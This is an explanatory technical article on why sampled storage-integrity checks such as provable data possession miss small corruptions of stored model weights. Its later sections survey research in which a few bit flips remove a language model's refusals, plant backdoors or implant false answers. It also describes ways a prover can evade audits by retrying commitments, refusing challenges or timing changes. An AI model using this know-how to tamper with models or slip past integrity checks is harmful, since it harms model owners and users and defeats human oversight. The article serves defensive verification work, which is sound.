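# Why sampled integrity checks miss small corruptions of neural-network parameters

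## What does a random check of stored blocks prove?

A sampled integrity check tests whether stored data has changed by reading a few randomly chosen pieces of it instead of the whole. Cryptographers worked out the main versions in the 2000s, for files that people keep on other people's computers. Today such a file may hold a neural network. Suppose a company has trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that the network learned in training and uses to compute its output. The University of Virginia's *Finding Model Size on Hugging Face* gives the file size as the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, so at two bytes each, the model takes up 14 gigabytes. The company stores the file with a cloud provider and deletes its own copy. Some months later, it wants to find out, without downloading all 14 gigabytes, whether the file has changed.

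PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes one common file format, designed by the company Hugging Face, as a simple header followed by raw data. According to the format's documentation on Docs.rs, the header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of parameters in that data. An integrity check can ignore this structure and treat the file as a series of fixed-size blocks. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, the 14-gigabyte model has about 3.4 million of them, and each holds 2,048 parameters.

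The company could check its stored model with a hash, a short fingerprint of data designed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. If the company hashed the model before uploading it, it has a trusted reference, meaning a value computed from the correct data before any tampering and kept where the provider cannot alter it. But the company still needs the stored file itself to compare it with that reference. Asking the provider for the hash proves little, because a dishonest provider could compute the hash once, save it, delete the model and send the same answer for years.

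Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs* (2007), describe a way round this. In their terms, the prover holds the data and the verifier checks the prover's answers. Before uploading the file, the verifier computes a hash that depends on both the file and a secret random key, and keeps the key and the hash. Later the verifier reveals the key and asks the prover for the hash. The prover could not have computed the hash before seeing the key, so a correct answer is strong evidence that it has the file. But each key works for only one check, and every check makes the prover read the whole file, which is a heavy load for an archive designed on the assumption that customers seldom read their data.

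### How provable data possession works

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues proposed provable data possession (PDP) in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007) and described it more fully in a journal article, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (2011). In this protocol, the server reads only a sample of the blocks and the owner keeps only a few keys. PDP relies mainly on tags, short values that the owner computes from blocks with a secret key and later uses to recognise unaltered blocks.

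The original tags use exponents and a product of large primes. A version that Shacham and Waters, in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability* (2008), built on the same plan needs only addition and multiplication, and is easier to follow:

1. Key generation. The owner picks a large prime $p$, a secret number $\alpha$, and a secret function $f$ that turns each block number $i$ into an unpredictable number $f(i)$. All arithmetic from here on is modulo $p$, meaning that only the remainder after division by $p$ counts.
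2. Tagging. The owner reads the content of block $i$ as a number $b_i$ and computes its tag, $t_i = f(i) + \alpha b_i$. Blocks and tags go to the server. The owner keeps the secrets and may delete the rest.
3. Challenge. The owner picks $k$ block numbers at random, picks a random multiplier $c_i$ for each, and sends both.
4. Answer. The server computes one sum over the blocks, $\mu = \sum c_i b_i$, and one over the tags, $\tau = \sum c_i t_i$, and returns the two sums.
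5. Verification. The owner checks that $\tau = \alpha\mu + \sum c_i f(i)$.

Suppose $p = 101$ and $\alpha = 7$, and blocks 2 and 5 contain 12 and 30, with $f(2) = 40$ and $f(5) = 9$. Their tags are 23 and 17. If the owner challenges these two blocks with multipliers 3 and 2, the server answers $\mu = 96$ and $\tau = 2$. The owner computes $7 \times 96 + 3 \times 40 + 2 \times 9 = 810$, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by $p$, and accepts because this matches $\tau$. If block 5 changes from 30 to 31, the server's $\mu$ becomes 98 and the owner's calculation gives 16, which no longer matches $\tau$. To hide the change, the server would have to shift $\tau$ by $\alpha$ times the difference in $\mu$, but it does not know $\alpha$. It cannot work out $\alpha$ from the stored blocks and tags, because each tag is masked by a different number $f(i)$ that the server also does not know. Since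 $f(i)$ depends on the block's position, the server also cannot use block 9 and its tag in place of block 5.

The answer stays short because the sum of several hundred tags is a valid tag for the sum of their blocks, so the server can send one pair of sums instead of the whole sample. Otherwise it would have to send every sampled block with its own tag, nearly 2 megabytes for 460 blocks of the example model. Shacham and Waters get the answer down to 20 bytes. In the simplest form of their scheme, each block is one number of about ten bytes and its tag is just as long, which doubles the storage needed. To reduce this, they also let many numbers share one tag. With 4,096-byte blocks and ten-byte numbers, the tags for the 14-gigabyte model would shrink to about 34 megabytes and the answer would grow to about 4 kilobytes.

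In PDP itself, the tag of block $i$ is $(h(i) \cdot g^{b_i})^d$ modulo $R$, where $R$ is the product of two secret primes, $g$ is a public base, $d$ is a secret exponent, and $h(i)$ is a value derived from the block number and a secret. Multiplying tags together therefore adds the block contents in the exponent. The server returns the product of the sampled tags, each raised to its random multiplier $c_i$. It also raises $g^s$, a fresh number from the challenge, to the power $\sum c_i b_i$ and returns a hash of the result. The owner undoes $d$ in the product of tags with a matching secret exponent and divides out the $h(i)$ factors, which leaves $g^{\sum c_i b_i}$. The owner then raises this to the secret power $s$, hashes it and compares the hash with the server's. Because the server sends the sum of the blocks only inside a hash, the size of its answer no longer depends on the size of a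 block.

Ateniese and colleagues give the example of a 4-gigabyte file split into a million blocks. The challenge takes 168 bytes, the answer takes 148 bytes, and the tags take up 128 megabytes on the server's disks. The key lengths they list add up to 400 bytes for the owner to store, although they print "about 3 Kbytes", apparently a slip for kilobits. The 14-gigabyte model would need about 440 megabytes of tags, but the challenge and answer would be no longer.

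The random multipliers force the server to have each sampled block, whereas a plain sum would show only that it has the sum of the blocks. Ateniese and colleagues also offer a faster variant, E-PDP, which sets every multiplier to 1 and which they say guarantees possession of the sum alone. Their timings come from this variant, which checked a 64-megabyte file in about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without. Shacham and Waters found an attack on a very similar scheme in which the server uses no more space than an honest one and still passes almost 9% of the time at standard settings. The 2011 article argues that the attack does not carry over directly, because it needs a number that the E-PDP server does not know, but concedes that other attacks might work. Anyone adapting the protocol to models would do better to keep the multipliers.

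The provider stores the tags on its own disks and can delete or overwrite them, but it cannot make a valid tag for an altered block as long as only the owner has the key. If someone altered the model before the owner computed the tags, every later check will pass on the altered version.

### What the method was built for

PDP was developed for archival storage, where providers hold enormous amounts of data for years and customers read little of it. Ateniese and colleagues were concerned that a provider might discard data that nobody reads and sell the space again, or lose data and hide the loss to protect its reputation. If a file is checked only when a customer asks for it, damage may be found too late to repair. Most earlier methods required reading the whole archive to audit it, which would tie up the disks.

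Sampling works very well against the first kind of misconduct. If the server has corrupted 1% of the blocks, a challenge to 460 random blocks exposes it with a probability above 99%. The next section derives the figure of 460, which holds for a file of ten thousand blocks or a million. For the example model, the server would read under 2 megabytes out of 14 gigabytes. A provider has to delete a lot of data to save money, which makes the deletion easy to detect by sampling.

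One per cent of this model is still about 34,000 blocks, or 70 million parameters. When less than that is corrupted, a sampled check is less likely to detect it. Curtmola, Khan and Burns wrote in *Robust Remote Data Checking* (2008) that spot checks, another name for sampled checks, "cannot detect corruption of small parts of the data (e.g., 1 byte)". Curtmola and Burns also co-wrote the 2007 paper that introduced the method, and the introduction to the 2011 article repeats the statement in almost the same words.

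Taken literally, "cannot" is too strong, because if even one bit of a sampled block has changed, its tag no longer matches and the check fails. But the sample will almost certainly miss a single altered block. When 460 blocks are drawn from a million, the chance of including any particular one is less than 1 in 2,000. Later in the 2011 article, Ateniese and colleagues explain more exactly that to catch a server that has corrupted one block, the auditor would have to read so many blocks that the check would lose the efficiency that sampling was meant to provide.

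The chance of detection therefore depends on how many blocks are changed, and the number of bytes or parameters changed matters only because it affects that count. Someone who alters 34,000 parameters of the example model, one in each of 34,000 blocks, corrupts 1% of the blocks and will probably be caught. If the 34,000 parameters are side by side, they fill only 17 blocks, and the check will probably miss the change. A small corruption is also called a "low-degree corruption", meaning a change confined to very few blocks or parameters. The term is unrelated to the degree of a polynomial.

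A provider that wants to resell disk space gains little from small corruptions. But Curtmola and colleagues note that changing a single bit can ruin an encrypted file, and that much data is worth far more than the space it fills. They therefore distinguish protecting the storage resource from protecting the data itself, and plain PDP does the former. A model needs the latter, because its content matters and people who tamper with it aren't trying to free up disk space. Researchers have nonetheless applied PDP's tools to models. In *Privacy-preserving and verifiable convolution neural network inference and training in cloud computing*, the owner of a convolutional network, a type used for image recognition, computes tags for its parameters before uploading it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies the sampling argument to a 7-billion-parameter language model, split into about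 27 million units, and also concludes that spot checks get weaker as the tampering gets sparser.

### Most of the file, a recoverable file, an unchanged file

When a provider passes a PDP check, the cryptography shows only that it can produce the blocks named in the challenge. The definition in Ateniese and colleagues requires nothing of the other blocks. The provider may also store the file in any form, such as compressed, provided it can restore the sampled blocks when asked. The conclusion that the provider probably holds most of the file is a statistical inference from the sampled blocks. A passed check doesn't establish that the whole original file can be recovered or that every byte is unchanged, though people may easily read it that way.

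An example from Juels and Kaliski shows that a file can change, pass a check and still be fully recoverable. Their protocol, a proof of retrievability (PoR), is meant to assure the verifier that the whole file is recoverable. The owner first adds redundancy to the file with an error-correcting code, then encrypts it and hides random check blocks, or sentinels, at secret positions. To run a check, the owner asks for some of the sentinels. Suppose the provider corrupts three random bits. The changes will probably miss the sentinels, which typically make up about 2% of the file, and the check will then pass. The owner can still recover the original completely, because the redundancy is enough to repair three bits. If the provider instead corrupts 20% of the file, each sentinel has about a one-in-five chance of exposing the corruption, so a check of a few hundred sentinels will almost certainly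 detect it.

In the three-bit case, the PoR check correctly indicated that the file was recoverable, but it did not show that the file was unchanged. The three wrong bits stay on the provider's disks until the owner fetches the file and decodes it, which repairs them. Juels and Kaliski point out that a provider can also pass the check and then refuse to hand over the file.

Shacham and Waters think the weakest claim, that the provider holds most of the file, is worth very little for most practical purposes. Their examples are a user who loses 10% of a file of accounts, and one who loses the compression tables of a compressed file and with them everything else in it. They also objected that the 2007 paper had not rigorously shown that anyone could extract even a significant part of the file from a server that passes. The 2011 article states such a theorem for the sampled blocks, but the theorem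 relies on an assumption about exponents that Shacham and Waters call strong and nonstandard. Their complaint about lost data seems fair for an archive whose customers need all of it back. It applies even more strongly to a model, because someone may have replaced just a few chosen parameters, and most of the tampered file could still be intact.

Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme can give a deterministic guarantee that every byte is unchanged without accessing all the blocks. PDP allows such a full check, since the owner may set $k$ to the total number of blocks. The answer would still be 148 bytes long, but the server would have to read all 14 gigabytes to compute it.

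## How likely is a random check to hit a small corruption?

A verifier can check 460 blocks, all 3.4 million, or any number in between. Let $N$ be the number of blocks in the file, $m$ the number of corrupted blocks and $k$ the number the verifier checks. The verifier picks $k$ different blocks, and every possible choice is equally likely. The detection probability $P$ is the chance that the sample includes at least one corrupted block.

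It is easiest to start with the chance of missing all of them. The verifier can choose $k$ blocks out of $N$ in $\binom{N}{k}$ ways, and $\binom{N-m}{k}$ of these choices contain only intact blocks. Therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

Drawing the blocks one at a time gives the same answer. Suppose a file has ten blocks, two of them corrupted, and the verifier checks three. The first block is intact with probability 8/10. If it is intact, the second is intact with probability 7/9, and if both are, the third is intact with probability 6/8. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance of missing the corruption, so $P$ is 53%.

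### How the sample grows as the corruption shrinks

For a file with millions of blocks, a pair of bounds is easier to use than the exact formula:

$$1 - e^{-km/N} \le P \le \frac{km}{N}.$$

The upper bound holds because each check has a chance of $m/N$ of landing on a corrupted block, and the chance that at least one of $k$ checks does so is at most the sum of their separate chances. The lower bound follows from drawing the blocks one at a time. Each miss leaves fewer intact blocks, so the chance that the next draw also misses is at most $1 - m/N$. The chance of missing $k$ times is therefore at most $(1 - m/N)^k$, which is at most $e^{-km/N}$. Liu and Tsai prove both bounds in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* and describe them as the standard argument behind PDP.

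The bounds also imply that the verifier must sample at least $PN/m$ blocks to reach a given detection probability $P$, and that $(N/m)\ln\frac{1}{1-P}$ blocks are always enough. For 99% detection, the required sample is between $0.99N/m$ and $4.6N/m$ blocks. The sample size is therefore of the order of $N/m$, and if an attacker corrupts half as many blocks, the verifier has to read up to twice as many.

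This explains the figure of 460 blocks in the PDP papers. If 1% of the file is corrupted, $N/m$ is 100 for a file of any size, and 4.6 times 100 is 460. In Ateniese and colleagues' example, 100 of 10,000 blocks are corrupted, and the exact formula gives a 99.1% chance that a check of 460 blocks hits at least one of them. If the server corrupts only one block, the chance falls to 460 in 10,000, or 4.6%.

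The 14-gigabyte model has about 3.4 million blocks, so 25 bad ones are a far smaller share of it. $km/N$ is 460 × 25 divided by 3.4 million, so a standard check finds the corruption about 0.34% of the time. For a model ten times as large with the same 25 bad blocks, the chance would be a tenth of that. Some attacks in the next section need no more than 25 changes.

If the verifier samples $k$ of the file's $N$ blocks, it misses a particular corrupted block with probability $1 - k/N$ and misses all $m$ corrupted blocks with probability at most $(1 - k/N)^m$. To reduce this bound to 1%, the verifier has to read a share of about $1 - 0.01^{1/m}$ of the file.

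| Corrupted blocks in the 14 GB model | Chance that 460 checks find one | Share to read for 99% detection | Data to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013% | 99% | 13.9 GB |
| 25 | 0.34% | 17% | 2.4 GB |
| 100 | 1.3% | 4.5% | 0.63 GB |
| 1,000 | 13% | 0.46% | 64 MB |
| 34,180 (1% of the file) | 99% | 0.013% | 1.9 MB |

Aslam, Popa and Rivest derived this rule in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* to help election officials decide how many precincts' paper ballots to recount by hand. They proved that the rule never gives too small a sample. At 99% confidence, the sample is at most five items larger than necessary, however many items there are. They also criticise laws that fix the sample at a percentage, such as the 1% that California required. A 1% sample gives 95% confidence only if there are at least about 300 bad items. In the example model, 1% is 140 megabytes,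 and reading that much would hit at least one of 25 corrupted blocks only 22% of the time.

A passed check is therefore weak evidence against a small corruption. If all 460 sampled blocks are intact, the verifier can be fairly sure that fewer than 34,000 blocks are corrupted. But if 25 were corrupted, the check would still pass 99.66% of the time. A verifier who thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of such tampering should lower that estimate only to 9.97%.

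Liu and Tsai calculate how large a sample is needed to check a quantized model, a copy that stores each parameter with fewer bits. To check whether a publisher made the copy faithfully, their verifier repeats the conversion for a sample of units of 256 parameters each. If 100 of the roughly 27 million units in their 7-billion-parameter model are wrong, their bounds put the sample needed for a 95% chance of detecting the corruption between 260,000 and 810,000 units. The exact formula gives about 800,000 units, or 3% of the model. A sample of 260,000 would give only about a 61% chance.

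In Liu and Tsai's design, every sampled unit comes with a Merkle path, a chain of hashes that ties it to a published fingerprint of the whole file. Each path has about 25 hashes and takes up 800 bytes, so the full proof takes up 0.2 to 0.65 gigabytes. The entire model, at four bits per parameter, is only about 3.5 gigabytes. Sending shared hashes once would make the proof a few times smaller. But the verifier also needs the original parameters behind each unit and must know they are authentic. If the only reference is a single hash of the original file, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer to repeat the whole conversion where possible.

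PDP avoids the large proof, but the server still has to read the sampled blocks. To detect 25 corrupted blocks with 99% probability, it would have to read about 575,000 random blocks, or 17% of the model. Ateniese and colleagues noted in 2011 that disk drives read data in sequence more than ten times as fast as in random order. On such a drive, reading the sample could take longer than reading the whole model in sequence.

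### Larger blocks and repeated checks

Larger blocks make each check more likely to find scattered changes, but only because each check reads more bytes. Suppose the 25 changes are far enough apart that each falls in its own block even when blocks are large. With 1-megabyte blocks, the model has about 13,400 blocks instead of 3.4 million, and 460 checks find at least one change 58% of the time. But the server now reads 480 megabytes instead of 1.9, and reading 480 megabytes as 4-kilobyte blocks would also give a 58% chance. Larger blocks do have practical advantages, since the server makes fewer separate reads and stores fewer tags.

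For the same amount of reading, larger blocks make a check less likely to find changes that lie side by side. A run of 100 kilobytes fills 25 small blocks but usually fits inside one large block, in which case the 480-megabyte check would find it only about 3.4% of the time. An attacker who can choose where to make the changes therefore has good reason to keep them together. Smaller blocks make such changes easier to find but require more tags. With 512-byte blocks and PDP's 128-byte tags, the tags would take up a quarter as much space as the model.

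The same trade-off appears in checks of computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing a cloud provider that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). Each block in this system covers a few layers of the network over a few training steps, rather than a piece of a file. At a fixed sampling rate, smaller blocks raise the detection probability, because replacing several layers then affects more blocks. Smaller blocks also slow training, because the provider has to record and hash more intermediate results. Jin, Zhang and colleagues recommend treating block size as a security setting, chosen along with the sampling rate.

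A verifier can also keep the sample small and repeat the check. If one check detects a corruption with probability $p$, then $t$ independent checks detect it with probability $1 - (1-p)^t$. For 25 corrupted blocks in the example model, a daily check of 460 blocks would have a 50% chance of detecting the corruption within about 206 days and a 99% chance within 1,369 days, nearly four years. By then the server would have read about 2.6 gigabytes, slightly more than in a single large check, because separate samples sometimes include the same block.

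*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) gives similar figures for a system that verifies a language model's answers. The provider splits each computation into chunks and proves that a sample of them is correct. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, the verifier drew three of 161 chunks at random, so a single bad chunk had a 1.9% chance of being selected. The chance of selecting a bad chunk at least once would reach 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160.

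These totals apply only if every audit has a chance to hit the same corruption. Lim and Yong point out that if nobody audits a request again, there is only one chance to catch a corruption in it. If a provider falsifies one answer today and a different one tomorrow, auditing tomorrow's answer does not help expose today's.

Stored files raise a similar problem, because someone might alter a model for an afternoon and restore it before the next check. *Proof of Storage-Time*, by Ateniese, Chen and colleagues, studies protocols meant to show that data stayed available throughout a storage period. Even if the data were always available, a provider could keep the 25 original blocks, just 100 kilobytes, and answer every challenge from them while running the altered model.

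Drawing a fresh, independent sample for each check is slightly less efficient than working through the file in a secret random order, but it means that any block could be read in any check. With a secret order, the verifier would read 460 blocks per check without repeating any, and would cover the whole file after about 7,430 checks. But the server sees which blocks the verifier asks for, so it could corrupt a block right after it was checked, knowing that the block wouldn't be read again until the next pass.

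Jin and colleagues argue that even an uncertain check is a strong deterrent, because a provider who is caught once permanently loses its customers' trust. The strength of the deterrent depends on what the attacker stands to lose. At a detection probability of 0.34%, a provider who compares only expected gains and losses would be deterred if getting caught cost at least about 300 times what the tampering earned. An intruder who has broken into the provider's systems may have no reputation to lose.

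### Checking important blocks more often

Some parts of a model may matter more than others, and perhaps the verifier should check those more often. Suppose it uses half of its 460 checks on the 10% of blocks it considers most important. The probability of detecting 25 corrupted blocks then rises from 0.34% to about 1.7% if they are all in that 10%, but falls to about 0.19% if they are all elsewhere.

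An attacker who knows the sampling rates will corrupt the blocks with the lowest ones. The rates of all $N$ blocks add up to $k$, so the average is $k/N$, and if some blocks have a higher rate than that, others must have a lower one. With uniform sampling, every block has a rate of exactly $k/N$, so the attacker can't find a block that is checked less often than the rest.

If blocks matter equally, no way of choosing $k$ blocks guarantees a higher chance of detection than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling achieves the $P$ of the original formula whichever $m$ blocks are corrupted. If an attacker corrupts $m$ blocks at random, any other choice of $k$ blocks also has probability $P$ of including a corrupted one. Keeping the sampling rates secret doesn't help, because this attacker ignores them.

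The odds change when an attacker can do more with one block than with another. Rivest (2007), in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, analyses a cheat who must corrupt precincts with a total of $C$ votes to change an election's result. If officials pick precincts to audit uniformly at random, the cheat does best by corrupting a few of the largest, because corrupting fewer precincts lowers the risk of being caught. Rivest assumes that the cheat knows each precinct's chance of a recount, since the law may specify the method. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in a later paper with the same title, warn that methods designed for precincts of equal size can waste effort or give less confidence when sizes vary.

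Rivest's solution is to recount a precinct of $v$ votes with probability $1 - e^{-v/w}$, where $w$ sets the overall amount of work. The precinct is therefore missed with probability $e^{-v/w}$. If officials decide on each precinct independently, these probabilities multiply, so corrupted precincts with a total of $C$ votes are all missed with probability $e^{-C/w}$. A cheat runs the same risk by corrupting a few large precincts as by corrupting many small ones with the same total number of votes. Setting $w = C/4.6$ gives a 99% chance of recounting at least one corrupted precinct.

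The same idea applies to a model if we can quantify the harm that corrupting each block could do. Suppose that 10% of the blocks are five times as useful to an attacker as the rest, so that corrupting five of them achieves as much as corrupting 25 ordinary ones. Under uniform sampling with 460 checks, the attacker would corrupt the five more useful blocks, and the probability of detection would be 0.07%. With Rivest's rates and the same expected number of checks, the probability is 0.24% whether the attacker corrupts those five or 25 ordinary blocks. Weighting therefore more than triples the worst-case detection probability, but the attacker still escapes more than 99.7% of the time.

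Judging how much a parameter matters is also much harder than counting votes, because votes add up, whereas the effect of changing one parameter may depend on which others have changed. A block that matters little to a model's ordinary performance may still be useful for a hidden change. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics of the weights to rank layers and directs checks to those ranked most critical for the output. The paper defines its scheme's error as the worst case over all wrong outputs, and notes that this error depends on how the verifier distributes its challenges. If the ranking overlooks a layer that an attacker can use, the worst case may lie in that layer.

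Concentrating the checks on certain blocks works better when an attack has to change those blocks. In the system that Jin and colleagues describe, anyone who poisons the training data has to change the blocks where the data enters the network, so the customer can concentrate the checks there. But someone who edits a stored model does not have to change any particular block. Uniform sampling is safer unless there is good evidence that an attack must change certain blocks.

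### Why the sample must come after the commitment

The formula for $P$ assumes that nobody chose the corrupted blocks with knowledge of the sample. If a server could predict the next 460 blocks, it could keep those 1.9 megabytes, delete the rest of the model and pass. An attacker could also avoid detection by altering only blocks outside the sample. To prevent this, the owner in PDP sends a fresh random key with every challenge. The server uses the key to work out which blocks to read, so it cannot know them before the key arrives.

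The owner's tags fix the correct content of a stored file before the first challenge. But a provider that trains a model or computes an answer produces new data, for which the customer has no tags. The provider must commit to all of this data, for example by sending a hash, before it learns which parts the customer will check. Otherwise it could prepare correct values for only those parts.

*ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing fine-tuning done by an outside provider, requires in its sampling formula that the set of bad steps be fixed before anyone draws the random numbers, and that those numbers be independent of it. *SciCheck* (2026), which verifies training runs, arranges this by having the trainer record a hash of the saved checkpoints on a public ledger after each pass through the training data. A number that does not exist yet, such as the hash of the ledger's next entry, then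 determines the sample.

Some protocols save a round of communication by deriving the sample from the prover's own commitment, a technique known as Fiat–Shamir. Anyone can recompute the sample, so the prover cannot lie about it, but the prover can try again with a new commitment. Lim and Yong describe a provider who fabricates an intermediate result, commits to it and starts over if the resulting sample includes the fabrication. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds. If an honest random draw would catch the fabrication 99% of the time, the provider needs about 100 attempts on average, which take about 1.25 seconds.

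To prevent this, Lim and Yong require randomness from outside the provider, either a fresh number from the auditor or the output of a public random source at a time agreed in advance. A trusted service must also record exactly one commitment for each request before the number becomes known. These rules stop the provider from retrying by registering many versions and picking one afterwards, or by choosing among past outputs of the public source.

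The verifier can also reveal information. In Jin and colleagues' system, customers may start auditing during training, which lets the provider see how often they check and which parts they seem to prefer. The provider can then shift its tampering towards the parts they check less. Jin and colleagues advise waiting to audit until all commitments are in. Customers who want to audit earlier can sample uniformly, which reveals no preference between parts, and draw a new sample for each audit, so that the provider can't use earlier samples to predict the next.

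A prover can also refuse to answer when a sample includes corrupted blocks, and blame a fault. Ateniese and colleagues count a failure to answer as a loss of data. If the verifier instead sends a new sample after each failure, the prover can keep refusing until it gets one without any corrupted blocks. This takes about 100 challenges on average for a corruption that a single check would catch 99% of the time. In the example model, the first sample will usually miss all 25 corrupted blocks.

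## How few parameters or training examples can change a model's behaviour?

Neural networks tolerate a lot of random damage, but a few well-chosen changes can ruin a network or give it a behaviour its owner never intended. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared random and targeted changes to ResNet-34, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The intact network correctly classified 72.5% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection. Shifting 100 randomly chosen parameters by 1 each did not measurably change its accuracy, but applying the same shift to the 100 parameters to which its errors were most sensitive reduced accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand categories.

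A translation network collapsed in the same way, but an older type of language model and a ResNet-34 trained on a different set of images lost nothing measurable from 100 chosen changes of that size. The damage depends on how far the parameters move as well as which ones move. Shifting 100 random parameters by 10 instead of 1 reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.2%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the contrast to the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Around a trained network, the loss rises steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in most. Their formula implies that a small random change to $k$ parameters typically has about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the effect of the worst change of the same overall size, or about a thousandth for a million parameters.

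Random damage occasionally hits something important. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each flipped about three in every 10,000 bits at random in OPT-125M, a small language model. Most trials left the model close to normal, despite roughly 200,000 flips, but in 26 of them its perplexity rose above 100. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 100 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely next words. In the collapses they examined closely, the researchers found single bits that could reproduce the damage alone. Because there are very few such bits, random faults usually miss them, and so do random checks.

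### Why one number can matter so much

Part of the reason is the way computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent $E$ and ten for a fraction $F$, and its ordinary values are $\pm(1 + F/1024) \times 2^{E-15}$. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, give the example of a parameter with the value 0.5:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
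| Original | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | 0.500488 |

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. Bfloat16, another popular 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Quantized models that store parameters as 8-bit integers are less vulnerable to bit flips, because no flip can push the stored integer outside −128 to 127.

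But a parameter can do harm without taking an extreme value. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that kept the altered parameter within the range of values already present in its layer. A single flip of this kind reduced the language model Qwen-1.8B to 0% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive. An earlier study they cite flipped the signs of 500 parameters in the same model, and its accuracy was still 94%.

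Some parameters also influence the output far more than others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single parameter, which they call a super weight, can raise a language model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. Apple's summary of this research, *The Super Weight*, lists between one and six super weights for each of nine models. Llama-7B has one, and the model produces no meaningful text without it. But removing thousands of other unusually large parameters, some of them larger than the super weight, has little effect.

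A super weight has this influence because it produces one very large intermediate value early in the network. Later layers pass this value on almost unchanged, whatever the prompt. Among other effects, the value lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Removing the super weight makes those words far more likely and the words that carry the meaning less likely.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by setting the published super weights to zero in five models, all of which collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-7B rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. A multiple-choice test can therefore badly understate the damage. In five other models, they removed the largest parameters instead, which had no measurable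 effect. This experiment shows only that size is a poor guide to importance, although they conclude from it that the phenomenon is not universal. One of those five models was Llama 3.1 8B, in which Guo and colleagues found 52 separate bits that could each push accuracy below chance when flipped alone.

Guo and colleagues tested seven language models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In bfloat16, flipping one bit reduced every model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from between 53% and 77% to 0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that the models no longer gave recognisable answers. The larger models were no safer than the smaller ones. When the researchers flipped bits only in parameters stored as 8-bit integers, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, while Gemma 3 12B needed five on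 one test and seven on another.

Other experiments switch off neurons, the units whose outputs a network combines. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 language models and reports that switching off three neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters destroyed its ability to write. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) finds the same weakness in models that process both images and text, though switching off an equal number of randomly selected neurons had a negligible effect. Switching off one neuron permanently by editing the file might require changing thousands of parameters, possibly in as many blocks, so these neuron counts cannot be used as values of $m$, the number of corrupted blocks.

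### Changes that leave the model working

Users notice immediately when a model produces nonsense, but they may not notice changes that leave its ordinary abilities intact, so those changes are the greater worry for a verifier.

The best-documented case is the removal of a language model's refusals. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) made ten open chat models comply with most harmful requests, which they had been trained to decline, by flipping between 5 and 25 bits in each model, each bit in a different parameter. On average, compliance with 159 harmful requests rose from 9% to 90%, while accuracy on ordinary tests fell by only 2.3 percentage points. Vicuna-7B, which had the least elaborate safety training, needed five flips. Llama 3 70B, the largest model, needed 18 and then complied with 98% of the requests. *PrisonBreak* reports that the automatic classifier used to judge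 the answers sometimes counted repetitive nonsense as harmful, though mostly for a cruder attack used for comparison.

The same paper compares these results with a known method that removes refusals by altering between 0.7 and 23.4 billion parameters. That method averaged 80%. Using it on a stored file would corrupt a large share of the blocks, and a sampled check would almost certainly detect the change. Twenty-five flips achieve at least as much but corrupt at most 25 blocks. In the 14-gigabyte example model, a check of 460 blocks would detect that corruption about 0.34% of the time.

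Backdoors need even fewer changes, at least in image classifiers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, installed one by flipping a single bit. On average, the altered networks gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6% of pictures with the trigger, and their accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends this to quantized classifiers, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy. Tests on ordinary pictures would therefore show almost no sign of either attack.

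Flipping a small number of bits can make a language model give a chosen wrong answer to a specific question. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) did this to three models with two questions: who the first president of the United States was, and which mountain is the highest in the world. It took three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, depending on the number format, seven in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. One flip was enough to make Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first. Answers that were less plausible to the model required more flips. Making it give two invented names took 32 flips in total and damaged its other abilities more.

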